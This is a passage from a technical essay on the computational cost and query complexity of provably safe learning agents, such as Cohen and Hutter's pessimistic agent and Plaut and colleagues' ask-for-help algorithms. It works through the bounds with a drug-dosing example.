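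This search can be very long if the world is noisy. Suppose each step of the history contains one fair coin flip that no model can predict. After 100 steps, even the true model assigns the history a probability of only about 10^−30, and the algorithm can't ignore the unchecked models until their total prior weight is less than that. If the k-th model on the list has a prior weight proportional to 1/k², the search must check roughly 10^30 models. A prior that falls off faster shortens the search, but it also gives far less weight to complicated models, including those that predict complicated dangers.

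Next, the algorithm looks k steps ahead, where k is the smallest whole number for which γ^k is at most the permitted error ε. It lists every possible k-step future, scores each by its discounted rewards, and then works backwards. At each point in each future, it calculates each available action's average score under each plausible model, keeps the lowest average for each action, and picks the action whose lowest average is highest. When it reaches the present, it queries the mentor if the result is zero, and otherwise makes the random comparison with the mentor described earlier.

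With two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes, so there are 8^k possible futures over k steps. The table shows how this number grows. Its last two rows are for the dosing program, which has two doses, two rewards, and measurements with ten levels each.

| Setting | Outcomes per step | Discount and error | Horizon | Futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
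| Two observations | 8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 22 | 7 × 10^19 |
| Two observations | 8 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 459 | 3 × 10^414 |
| Three measurements | 4,000 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 22 | 10^79 |
| Twenty measurements | 4 × 10^20 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 22 | 10^453 |

A machine that scored 10^18 futures per second would need just over a minute for the first row and about 10^396 seconds for the second, not counting the time to compare the models. The prior-based approach has the advantage that the state dimension doesn't appear in its learning bounds, but the last two rows show that the dimension greatly affects how much computation exhaustive planning takes.

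These numbers are for one exhaustive algorithm, and a better one might skip most of the futures. Under the usual assumptions, the hardness results rule out only an algorithm that is fast on every problem.

### One minimum or a minimum at every step

The algorithm doesn't exactly compute the policy that Cohen and Hutter define. Their definition takes a single minimum over models for each whole policy, so one model has to apply to the entire future. The algorithm takes a new minimum at every step, so the adversary can switch models along the way. Because of this extra freedom, the algorithm's worst-case value is never higher than the definition's, and it can be much lower.

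An example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how the worst case depends on whether an adversary can switch models. An agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, one leading to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to a room with nothing, and returns to the doors after each visit. In one model the left door leads to the reward, and in the other the right door does. If the model is fixed, the agent knows which door to choose after trying one. Even if its first guess is wrong, it gets the reward on every later visit, which gives a value of γ³/(1 + γ), or about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 when γ = 0.9. If the adversary can switch models between visits, it can make every choice wrong, so the worst-case value is 0.

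Under the definition, the agent would therefore usually try a door itself, while the algorithm makes it ask the mentor. Here that adds only one query, because the result rules out one of the models and the agent then updates its posterior. In general, a planner that takes the minimum at every step assigns no value to gathering information. It would treat a blood test that shows how quickly a patient clears the drug as useless, since a different model might apply by the next dose. The agent still learns from test results once it has them, but it won't plan to get them. Brice and colleagues warn that letting the model change at each step can be "unnecessarily conservative".

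The precedent theorem still holds after this change. If μ_E, the model in which E ends all reward, is in the plausible set, the adversary can choose it at every step from E onwards. An action that causes E therefore still has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent avoids it or defers as before. Cohen and Hutter's proofs that the agent eventually matches its mentor and that queries become rare apply to the single minimum. Those results are not guaranteed to hold here, so the agent may ask for help more often.

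In return, taking the minimum at each step makes the calculation much simpler, because the algorithm can work backwards one decision at a time. It can't do this with a single minimum, because the best continuation under one model may be bad under another, so the planner must track what each candidate plan would earn in every model. The most naive alternative is to compare all complete policies, of which there are about 2^(6 trillion) in the first row of the table.

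Using an existing solver for the single minimum would introduce a different problem, because Brice and colleagues allow policies that act at random, while the safety of Cohen and Hutter's agent depends on considering only deterministic ones. A random policy can do better in the worst case than any deterministic policy. In the Heaven or Hell problem, flipping a coin has a value of one half in both worlds. An agent that could choose this policy would no longer have a worst-case value of zero, so it might flip the coin instead of calling the mentor. The proof of the precedent theorem would also fail, since a plan with only a 50% chance of causing the forbidden event can have a positive worst-case value.

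The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) maximises expected value, so it avoids the computation that a worst-case objective requires. It still relies on an incomputable prior and on optimal planning, so the first two computational barriers remain.

### Easy cases, and what they leave out

Hardness results concern the worst problems in a class, so almost every problem that arises in practice could still be easy, as many large logic puzzles are. Brice and colleagues' own solver needs exponential time in the worst case, yet it was much faster than the previous one on standard test problems. Good typical performance isn't quite enough for safety, though, because a planner that gives wrong answers on a few unusual problems could give them in exactly the situations where a mistake is fatal.

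The posterior is easy to compute when the list of hypotheses is short. With N world-models, each update takes N multiplications, provided that the probability each model assigns to the latest observation can be computed quickly. Optimal planning over the list is still PSPACE-complete, but Kosoy's agent avoids this by planning for only one hypothesis at a time. That planning is fast because the states in each hypothesis are fully visible, and the safety check goes through the list one hypothesis at a time. Computation time then depends mainly on the length of the list, which doubles with every unknown yes-or-no fact.

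Conjugate models can handle infinitely many hypotheses with very little computation, because updating the prior changes a few numbers and leaves its mathematical form the same. Suppose the dosing program treats the chance that a full dose helps as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely at first. The posterior then depends only on the number of successes and failures. After 400 successes and no failures, the predicted probability that the next dose helps is 401/402, or 99.75%.

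That calculation is exact, but the model leaves out kidney function, so the program would still give the full dose to the patient with weak kidneys. Keeping separate counts for each kind of patient would solve this, but the program would have no data on any kind it had not yet treated.

Uncertainty sets are easier to handle if they separate by state, a property called rectangularity. The adversary can then choose what happens after each state independently of the others, so finding the worst case for a fixed policy becomes an ordinary planning problem for the adversary. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, considers sets that separate by both state and action and contain all transition probabilities within a certain distance of an estimate. For two common ways of measuring that distance, the largest single error and the sum of the errors,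 the problem can be solved in a number of arithmetic steps that is polynomial in the number of states and actions, regardless of how many digits the probabilities have. Asadi proves hardness results for other distances in the same family.

Whether separability helps also depends on the goal. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that minimising the worst-case regret is NP-hard even if the set separates by state and action. Regret compares the agent with the best policy for the model the adversary chose, which makes the states interdependent again. For discounted reward, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) places the problem in PSPACE for sets that separate by state and are convex with flat sides. This is only an upper limit on the difficulty, and faster methods may exist.

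In the dosing example, separating by state means the kidneys could clear the drug in one kind of patient while the liver clears it in another. The program's plans then lose the link between patients that let it apply one physician's answer to many cases. An agent that keeps a full posterior can restore the link after each observation, but it then has to compute that posterior.

The fast algorithms for separable sets also have to go through the states one by one. Their running time is polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

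## The case for regularity: asking for help in unfamiliar states

A learner can skip the calculations of Bayesian inference if it never tries to predict what its actions will do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues use distances between states instead of a prior, for reasons of tractability. Bayesian inference needs a prior that includes the true world-model, or something close to it, and an environment simple enough for the agent to compute or approximate the posterior. A finite list of environments can meet both conditions, but they consider such a list unrealistic for many real problems. By contrast, if each state is a patient described by twenty measurements, finding the distance between two states takes twenty subtractions and a little more arithmetic. They still write that abandoning Bayesian methods would be premature.

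### Safety as a product of probabilities

In the model, the agent's payoff at each step is the probability that it avoids catastrophe on that step, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Because of this condition, the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps, even if the risks on different steps are connected.

Most learning theory adds up payoffs, which would hide the difference between a small risk and certain disaster. Suppose each payoff is the probability of surviving that step. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 on each of 1,000 steps has the same total, 999, as an agent with 999 payoffs of 1 and a single payoff of 0. But the first agent has a 37% chance of surviving all 1,000 steps, while the second is certain not to survive.

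Regret compares the two products on a logarithmic scale:

log ∏ μ_t(s_t, π^m(s_t)) − log ∏ μ_t(s_t, a_t),

where s_t is the state at step t and a_t is the agent's action. A regret of 0.01 means that the agent's chance of survival is about 99% of what the mentor's actions would have given in the same states. The mentor can be imperfect, but its payoff must always stay above some fixed positive number. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should pursue the application.

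The agent never observes its payoffs. When a patient survives, it can't determine whether the dose carried a risk of one in ten or one in a million, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Since the payoffs don't influence what the agent does, its behaviour satisfies the guarantee simultaneously for every payoff function that obeys local generalization.

Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization by arguing that transferring knowledge between similar situations seems fundamental to intelligence. Local generalization also follows from the ordinary Lipschitz condition if the mentor always picks the safest action. Suppose the program gives patient B the dose that the physician chose for patient A, who is at distance D from B. That dose is at most L × D less safe for B than for A. For A, it is at least as safe as the dose the physician would choose for B, which is at most L × D safer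 for B than for A. The copied dose is therefore at most 2L × D less safe for B than the dose the physician would choose for B.

If the mentor can make mistakes, local generalization is an assumption about the mentor as well as the world. A physician who makes one blunder but treats all similar patients correctly violates it, because copying the blunder on a similar patient would be far worse than how the physician would treat that patient.

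### Why asking rarely can fail

Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake, but an agent can still make too many mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove this with an environment whose states are the numbers from 0 to 1, drawn uniformly at random. The interval consists of f equal sections, and in each section either of two actions may be the right one.

The right action has a payoff of 1 throughout each section. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the section's edges, but its payoff falls as steeply as L allows, to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, and averages 1 − L/(4f). Because both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, the right action can switch from one section to the next without breaking local generalization. An agent that queries in one section therefore learns nothing about the others.

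An agent that has never asked in a section can only guess there. If it asks in few sections, it is wrong on about half of its T steps, and its risks add up to about

(T/2) × L/(4f) = LT/(8f).

The proof depends on choosing f, the number of sections, well. With too few sections, the agent can ask for help in all of them. With as many sections as time steps, the risks add up to only about L/8. Plaut and colleagues set f to about √(QT), where Q is the expected number of queries. If Q grows more slowly than T, f is eventually far larger than Q and far smaller than T.

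With L = 1, a hundred million steps and 10,000 queries, there are a million sections, and the queries reach at most 1% of them. No single mistake carries a risk above one in two million, but the agent makes about 50 million mistakes, and their risks add up to about 12.4. The agent therefore survives with probability e^−12.4, or about four in a million, whereas the mentor is perfectly safe. As T grows, the agent's chance of catastrophe tends to 1.

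The mentor in this construction has to know the answers to a million unrelated questions. The VC dimension of a policy class measures this kind of complexity. It is the size of the largest set of states to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Here it equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as T grows, and a fixed bound on it would exclude this example.

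Such a limit isn't enough if a tiny change in the state can turn a safe action into a fatal one. A companion result shows this by dropping local generalization. The mentor takes action 1 in one secret section and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. These policies have a VC dimension of only 2. With the same numbers as before, the agent has at most a 1% chance of finding the secret section by asking, and it will visit that section about 100 times. Taking action 0 there causes a catastrophe, but if the agent tries action 1 in a section where it hasn't asked, it has almost certainly picked the wrong section, which is also catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe again tends to 1 as T grows. By the standards of ordinary learning theory, an agent that always took action 0 would be good enough, since it errs on only one step in a million.

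### Following a default learner and asking when its advice is unfamiliar

The solution combines the two assumptions. A limit on the complexity of the mentor's policy keeps the number of mistakes small, and local generalization limits the harm from each one.

At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm, called the default learner, proposes an action. The agent then looks for the nearest state in which it has asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor says and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random so that the default learner keeps improving.

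Suppose the default learner proposes a full dose for the patient with weak kidneys. If the physician has chosen full doses only for patients with healthy kidneys, the nearest match is far away and the program asks for help. It would ask even if the physician had recently halved the dose for an almost identical patient, because that decision doesn't show that a full dose is safe. When there is a match within ε, under local generalization the proposed action adds a risk of at most Lε, even if the physician would have done something else.

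The agent doesn't need to know L, because ε depends only on the horizon T and the state dimension n. In the later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues use ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). As T grows, ε shrinks to zero, and so does Lε, whatever L is. The threshold rule also uses only the distance to the nearest match, never the coordinates of the states. Setting ε does require n, although an overestimate would also work, with more queries. Calculating the total risk for a particular horizon still requires L.

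The original algorithm used a default learner called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. The later paper proves, through three reductions, that any sufficiently good learner can replace Hedge. Each reduction turns a method for one problem into a method for a harder one.

The first reduction takes a learner that sees the correct action after every step and adapts it to work with occasional queries. The agent asks for help on about k of its T steps, chosen at random, and shows the learner only those steps. If the learner would make at most R(k) mistakes over k steps with full feedback, its expected number of mistakes over all T steps is now at most (T/k) × R(k). The second reduction adds the threshold rule, which limits the extra risk from each of these mistakes to Lε.

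In a simplified dosing problem, the program uses only kidney function, so n = 1, and the physician halves the dose below some cutoff. The program starts with 101 candidate policies, one for each whole-percentage cutoff from 0 to 100. If it follows the majority of the remaining candidates, each corrected mistake eliminates at least half of them, so six corrections are enough. With a horizon of a hundred million doses, the paper's settings are k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.0001. The program asks for help at random about one time in a hundred, so it makes a hundred mistakes, on average, before a random query corrects it. Six corrections therefore take at most about 600 mistakes. With L = 0.5, each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.00005, so the total added risk is at most about 3%.

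The unfamiliar states add few queries. When the program asks and the physician confirms the proposed dose, the patient must be more than 0.0001 away from every earlier patient stored with that dose, so there is room for only about 10,000 such patients per dose. When the physician disagrees, the default learner has made one of its 600 or so mistakes. In total, the program asks about 1.02 million times, or on 1% of its steps. If the horizon is ten thousand times as long, the bound on total risk falls from 3% to 0.3%. Each additional measurement makes room for many more unfamiliar patients, so these figures get much worse as n grows.

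This class of policies has a Littlestone dimension of six, which means that an adversary choosing the patients could force even the best possible learner to make six mistakes. If the cutoff could be any number, the adversary could always find another patient between the cutoffs not yet ruled out, so the number of mistakes would have no limit. The main theorem allows such a class if its VC dimension is finite and the states are "smooth", meaning that the next state is partly random, so no small set of states can be too likely. With smooth states, the number of mistakes under full feedback grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

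For a single measurement, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that handles arbitrary cutoffs without assuming smoothness. It divides the range into intervals, asks for help once in each, and splits any interval it has used many times. With a hundred million steps and L = 0.5, one setting keeps the total added risk below 0.02% with at most five million queries. An adversary can still force endless mistakes, but they must fall ever closer to the cutoff, where the wrong dose is hardly worse than the right one. In this respect, avoiding catastrophe is easier than ordinary online learning, which counts every mistake in full.

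### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The results so far compare the agent with the mentor in the states the agent visits. This comparison is too lenient for a Markov decision process, where the next state depends on the current state and action. An agent in a trap could meet this standard, just as it could meet asymptotic optimality. The third reduction therefore compares the agent's total reward with that of a mentor that starts in the same state and follows its own path.

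Plaut and colleagues split this regret into two parts. *State-based regret* is the reward the mentor earns on its own path minus the reward the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, and it measures whether the agent has ended up in worse states. *Action-based regret* is the reward the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states minus the reward the agent earns, and it measures whether the agent has chosen worse actions in those states.

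The results on avoiding catastrophe already limit the action-based part. For the state-based part, local generalization has to apply to transitions as well, so that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance. Imagine the agent and the mentor starting together and having the same luck. They can separate only if the agent departs from the mentor's action and this changes the next state. The chance that they ever separate is at most R, the bound on the agent's total added risk. After that, the agent loses at most one unit of reward per step, so

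regret ≤ (T + 1) × R.

In the simplified dosing problem, the total risk R is 3%, so the program's total reward falls short of the physician's by at most about 0.03T. If R stayed constant as the horizon T grew, the agent could lose a fixed share of the available reward however long it ran. Because R shrinks to zero, regret grows more slowly than T.

The third reduction defines payoffs that represent certain transition probabilities. The agent's guarantee already covers all suitable payoffs, so the algorithm stays the same. Rewards don't have to vary smoothly between states, because the default learner limits how often the agent departs from the mentor.

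Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets. Earlier results, including Kosoy's, assumed finitely many states, but a real agent may never see the same state twice. However, this agent is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, while Kosoy's bound compares an agent with the best possible policy.

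### What the guarantee assumes

The agent must start with a class of policies that includes the mentor's. This resembles the requirement that a prior include the true world-model, but it is less demanding in one way, since the class only has to describe what the physician does, not how drugs work. If the class leaves out the mentor's policy, each unsupervised action still adds a risk of at most Lε. But the limit on the number of mistakes no longer holds, so small risks can accumulate as they do in the impossibility proof.

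The agent must also observe the whole state. If the patient record leaves out a second drug, two patients with identical records may need different doses. The distance between the records is then zero, so the program will copy the wrong dose without asking for help.

The guarantee requires exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. Researchers have built many imperfect detectors, but nobody knows whether the standard ones measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization. If a detector measures the patient with weak kidneys as close to the healthy ones, the guarantee does not apply.

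The basic theorems cover two actions. With more than two, the agent can run a separate learner for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it, but this multiplies the bounds by the number of actions. The default learner may have to search an enormous list of candidate policies, so this approach can be computationally demanding too. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

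### Abstaining when there is no mentor

Human supervisors may be too scarce to watch over every deployed system. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no supervisor. It can either abstain or commit, which means following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes by at most L times the distance between inputs, and it is positive at one known input, the origin. Inputs further from the origin are less familiar.

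The first impossibility theorem shows that the agent needs caution. Suppose committing earns 1 − L × (distance from the origin), and very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Then an agent that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret. Waiting a fixed number of steps first, or committing with some fixed probability, still gives infinite expected regret, so the agent has to take the input's distance into account.

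The second theorem shows the limits of caution when all inputs are far from familiar ones. Every input lies at distance T from the origin, and committing earns either 1 everywhere or 1 − L × (distance from the origin). The agent may lose about LT at once if it ever commits, but may give up a reward of 1 on each of T steps if it never does. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent cannot safely find out which case it is in.

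Between these extremes, the agent can learn. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains outside a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin. It divides the region into small bins and commits in each one until it has high confidence, based on the rewards there, that committing does harm. For one measurement and 500,000 steps, the radius is about 13 and the bins are about 0.013 wide. With L = 1, the worst reward the agent risks is then about −13. This is bad but small compared with the 500,000 steps over which the agent can recover. If inputs arrive independently from any fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than T.

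This guarantee is weaker than the one with a mentor. The algorithm has to know L and the amount of noise in the rewards, because it uses both to decide when the evidence against a bin is conclusive. More importantly, it learns that an action is harmful by taking it and causing harm. A dosing program of this kind would learn where full doses become dangerous by giving them to patients within the trusted region. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable, since a long enough horizon can make up for any loss. The model therefore excludes traps, from which an agent can never recover.

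The simulations use a single measurement and horizons of up to 500,000 steps, with ten runs per algorithm. Inputs come from either a Gaussian distribution, where extreme values are very rare, or a Cauchy distribution, where they are fairly common. The reward for committing is either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the distance from the origin. The comparison includes an agent that always commits, one that always abstains, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that explores without regard to distance.

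The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. Lipschitz UCB1 did well in three, including the one where distant inputs were harmful but rare, but it did extremely badly when they were both harmful and common. However, with the theorem's settings, about 5% of the Cauchy inputs fall outside the trusted region at the longest horizon, and the cautious algorithm abstains on those even if committing would have been safe. The simulations illustrate the theory more than they test it, since they involve only one dimension and artificial rewards. Liaw and Plaut also found no other risk-sensitive algorithm suitable for a fair comparison, so the results show an advantage over reckless exploration but not over other cautious algorithms.

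## Why the number of queries grows exponentially with dimension

The dosing program that asks about only 1% of its patients records a single measurement per patient. With more measurements, a similarity-based learner needs far more answers from the physician. Each answer covers only the patients within a distance ε of the one the program asked about, so the program needs enough answers to cover the whole space of possible patients. The covering number of a space is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that can cover it.

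### Filling a space with neighbourhoods

Suppose each of n measurements runs from 0 to 1, so the possible patients form a unit cube. Cutting every side into ten equal parts gives 10^n cells. The number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the cube also grows exponentially with n, however they are arranged. Each ball has volume v_n ε^n, where v_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Their total volume must be at least 1, the volume of the cube, so there must be at least 1/(v_n ε^n) balls. With ε = 0.1, that minimum is 239 balls for three measurements and about 4 × 10^21 for twenty.

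The same volumes determine how often a new patient resembles an old one. If patients fill the cube evenly, the chance that a new patient falls within 0.1 of a given earlier one is at most one in 239 with three measurements and one in 4 × 10^21 with twenty. Two random patients are typically about 0.7 apart with three measurements and 1.8 apart with twenty. With twenty measurements, almost every patient would therefore stay unfamiliar, unless the measurements were so closely related that patients varied in far fewer directions.

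### The mentor bounds as the dimension grows

Plaut and colleagues' agent makes about k random queries in T steps. It also asks for help in unfamiliar states, those with no matching answer within ε, at most about 1/ε^n times for each action. The total added risk is at most about LεT/k, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the mentor's policy.

A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful but leaves room for many more unfamiliar states. In the later of their two papers, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives

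queries ≈ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and total added risk ≈ T^(−1/(2n+2)).

Lost reward is at most about T times the total risk, so its bound has the same exponent as the number of queries. That exponent is 0.75 for one measurement and 0.976 for twenty. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large n.

Over T steps, the agent makes queries on a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of them. For this fraction to fall to 10%, T must reach 10^(2n+2). The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the earlier paper by the same authors.

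| State dimension n | Steps needed, later paper | Steps needed, earlier paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| 3 | 10^8 | 10^14 |
| 10 | 10^22 | 10^42 |
| 20 | 10^42 | 10^82 |
| 100 | 10^202 | 10^402 |

At one decision per second, 10^8 steps take about three years, and 10^22 steps take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. Reducing the share of queries from 10% to 1% would square the number of steps.

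In the final version of the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and that the total risk falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)). If the agent asks at random with probability p, their earlier analysis limits its mistakes to a multiple of 1/p², and the later one limits them to a multiple of 1/p, so the later agent can ask less often. With ten measurements and 10^22 steps, the two bounds on risk are nearly equal, but the earlier bound on queries is 30% of the steps and the later one is 10%.

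Other settings would help only to a limited extent. Suppose the agent asks at random on at most a tenth of its steps and has to keep εT/k at or below 1. Then ε can be at most 0.1, which allows about 10^n unfamiliar states. For those to make up no more than a tenth of the steps, T must be at least 10^(n+1).

In the simplified dosing problem, suppose the physician's rule still takes six corrections to learn when the program records more measurements. Going from one measurement to three then raises the share of patients the program randomly asks about from 1% to 10%, and the limit on total added risk from 3% to 30%. With twenty measurements, the share rises to 65% and the limit exceeds 100%, so the limit no longer guarantees anything.

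These figures leave out another factor that grows exponentially. The bound on the number of unfamiliar states is proportional to D^n, where D is the greatest distance between any two states the agent meets. Because D depends only on those states, the theorem can cover state spaces of unlimited size. In the unit cube, D can be as large as √n, so D^n can reach 100,000 for ten measurements and about 10^13 for twenty. The bound is loose here, since comparing volumes gives a factor of only about 400 for ten measurements when ε is small.

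Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded data could remove the need to cover the whole space with queries. A hospital's records could replace many calls to the physician, but they would have to cover the same space. That would take records from 10^20 patients, far more than any hospital has treated.

### Whether any algorithm could do better

The bounds above show what particular algorithms achieve. Proving that the exponential growth is unavoidable requires a lower bound that applies to every algorithm.

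In a Lipschitz bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks a point in a space, such as a combination of drug doses, and receives a noisy reward whose average obeys the Lipschitz condition. If the space's covering number grows at least as fast as 1/ε^n, every algorithm has worst-case regret of order at least T^((n+1)/(n+2)) after T rounds (Slivkins, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2019).

The proof uses a reward function that averages 1/2 everywhere except in one cell of width ε, where the average rises by about ε. Because rewards are noisy, detecting this rise takes about 1/ε² tries in the right cell, and in n dimensions there are about 1/ε^n cells to check. Finding the right cell therefore takes about 1/ε^(n+2) steps, and until then the agent loses about ε per step. To bring the average loss down to 0.1, it needs about 10^(n+2) steps, or 10^12 for n = 10.

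Some reward functions are much easier. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) describes a "zooming" algorithm that concentrates on promising points. Its regret bound has the same form, with n replaced by a "zooming dimension" that counts only the near-optimal part of the space and can be as low as zero. The first version of this work, *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008), bases its lower bound on a notion of dimension that allows for spaces with more dimensions in some places than in others. A dosing program can't rely on zooming, because it doesn't choose which patients arrive.

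The bound for Liaw and Plaut's mentor-free agent has the same exponent, (n+1)/(n+2), and includes a term for inputs outside the agent's trusted region. That region expands with the horizon, so the bound also contains a factor of (ln T)^(n+1). With ten measurements and 10^12 steps, this factor is about 7 × 10^15, which makes the bound uninformative.

For decision processes with continuous states, the known lower bounds are weaker. *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner and Ryabko, 2013) divides the state space into m^n cells and treats all the states in a cell as one. This grouping adds about T/m to the regret, and learning about the cells adds about m^n √T. The best choice of m gives regret of about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The exponent is the same as in the later mentor bounds, although Ortner and Ryabko's agent has no mentor and must be able to recover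 from its errors.

But their lower bound is only of order √T in every dimension. In *A Tractable Algorithm For Finite-Horizon Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Gampa, Kondamudi and Lakshmanan (2019) raise it to T^(2/3) for algorithms that divide the state space into cells. Neither exponent depends on n, so neither result shows that exponential growth is necessary.

The mentor setting has a similar gap, because Plaut and colleagues' impossibility theorem uses a single measurement and a mentor whose policy becomes more complicated as T grows. Their construction extends to n measurements if we divide the unit cube into 10^n cells, choose the right action in each cell independently, and make both actions perfectly safe at the boundaries. If patients fill the cube evenly, an agent that has asked in fewer than half the cells is wrong on at least about a quarter of its steps, and those mistakes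 carry an average risk of L/(20(n + 1)). An agent with an arbitrarily complicated mentor therefore needs exponentially many queries to keep even its average risk low.

The positive theorems exclude such mentors by limiting the VC dimension of the policy class. For the mentors these theorems cover, Plaut and colleagues prove no lower bound that grows with n. The bandit results don't imply one either, because a bandit learns from noisy rewards, whereas a mentor reveals the chosen action at once.

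For some simple mentors, the program can avoid asking exponentially many questions. Suppose the physician's rule is one of 101 known candidates. The program could ask whenever the remaining candidates disagree about a patient, and otherwise take the action they agree on. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so the program asks at most 100 times and never departs from the physician's rule, however many measurements there are. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025) note in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* that this method, called CAL, asks for the fewest labels of any method that never errs, but is generally slow to compute.

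Réveillard and colleagues study a faster relative of CAL for a question-answering service. Each question is a point in n-dimensional space, and each standard answer is correct throughout one convex region. The program answers a new question itself only if the question is a weighted average of earlier ones to which the expert gave the same answer. That answer is then certain to be right, because the regions are convex. If questions arrive independently and are spread over the whole space, the expected number of calls to the expert grows like (log T)^n.

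For a fixed n, this eventually grows much more slowly than the mentor bounds. But Réveillard and colleagues explain that the number of calls starts to fall substantially only after exponentially many questions, because the weighted averages of fewer points fill almost none of the space. They prove only for n = 1 that no algorithm can do better. They also show that an adversary who chooses the questions can force a cost proportional to T even in one dimension.

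The experiments used a bolder version that guesses when a question is much closer to one group of answered questions than to any other. They tested it on 1,103 groups of questions from the website Quora. The language model that worked best represented each question with 4,096 numbers, compared with 784 and 1,024 for the other two, so a high raw dimension does not necessarily ruin performance. However, that model was also the newest and largest. The bolder version also sometimes guesses wrong, and the penalty for a wrong guess was only ten times that for a call to the expert, far milder than a catastrophe.

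### What extra smoothness buys

A stronger assumption than the Lipschitz condition can reduce the exponent. The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1982 that if a function has s bounded derivatives, the best achievable worst-case error in estimating it from T noisy measurements shrinks like

T^(−s/(2s+n)).

Reaching an error of 0.1 therefore takes about 10^(2+n/s) measurements, ignoring constants. With s = 1, this is 10^(n+2), as for Lipschitz bandits. In ten dimensions, going from one derivative to five reduces the requirement from 10^12 to 10^4. In a hundred dimensions, five derivatives still leave it at 10^22, so smoothness has to increase with the dimension to keep the number of measurements down. Assuming this much smoothness is also demanding, since five derivatives in ten dimensions means limits on about 3,000 separate partial derivatives.

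Plaut and colleagues' agent can't exploit this kind of smoothness. Extra derivatives help because the slope at one point predicts values further away, but the agent never observes the risk or its slope.

### Certifying a safe region with a kernel

Gaussian-process methods do measure something related to the risk. Suppose the dosing program can choose a combination of drug doses, x, and then take a noisy measurement of a safety score, g(x), which must never fall below a limit h. After t measurements, listed in a vector z, the Gaussian process predicts g(x) with mean and variance

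m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ z

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K contains the kernel's similarities between the treatments measured so far, k(x) contains their similarities to x, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, let the program use a treatment only if m(x) − √(β v(x)) is at least h. They choose β so that, with high probability, the true score is never below this cautious estimate. The program first tries treatments at random from a small set already known to be safe, and later picks the most promising treatment it has certified.

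SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, also begins with a few safe treatments and adds the assumption that g is Lipschitz with constant L. If the cautious estimate for one treatment is 0.05 above h and L is 0.5, every treatment within 0.1 of it is also safe. SafeOpt next measures the most uncertain treatment among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. With high probability it never chooses an unsafe treatment, but it can't cross an unsafe gap, so it may never find a better treatment on the other side.

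Turchetta and colleagues extended the idea to decision processes in 2016, using the example of a rover exploring Mars. The rover enters a new state only if that state is certified safe and the rover has certified routes to it and back. Requiring a way back rules out traps, but the rover must then know in advance where each action leads.

All these methods depend on a measurable warning before a disaster, such as a drug level approaching a toxic limit, so they don't work when the first sign of a risk is a patient's death.

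### Why the smoothest kernels look cheap

The number of measurements these methods need depends on the information gain, γ_T, the most that T measurements can reveal about the unknown function. Srinivas and colleagues showed in 2010 that, without safety constraints, regret is at most about √(Tγ_T). The table's upper bounds on regret combine this result with bounds on γ_T from Vakili and colleagues (2021), and its lower bounds come from Scarlett and colleagues (2017). The entries for the Matérn kernel omit logarithmic factors.

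| Kernel | Information gain | √(Tγ_T) | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, smoothness ν | T^(n/(2ν+n)) | T^((ν+n)/(2ν+n)) | T^((ν+n)/(2ν+n)) |
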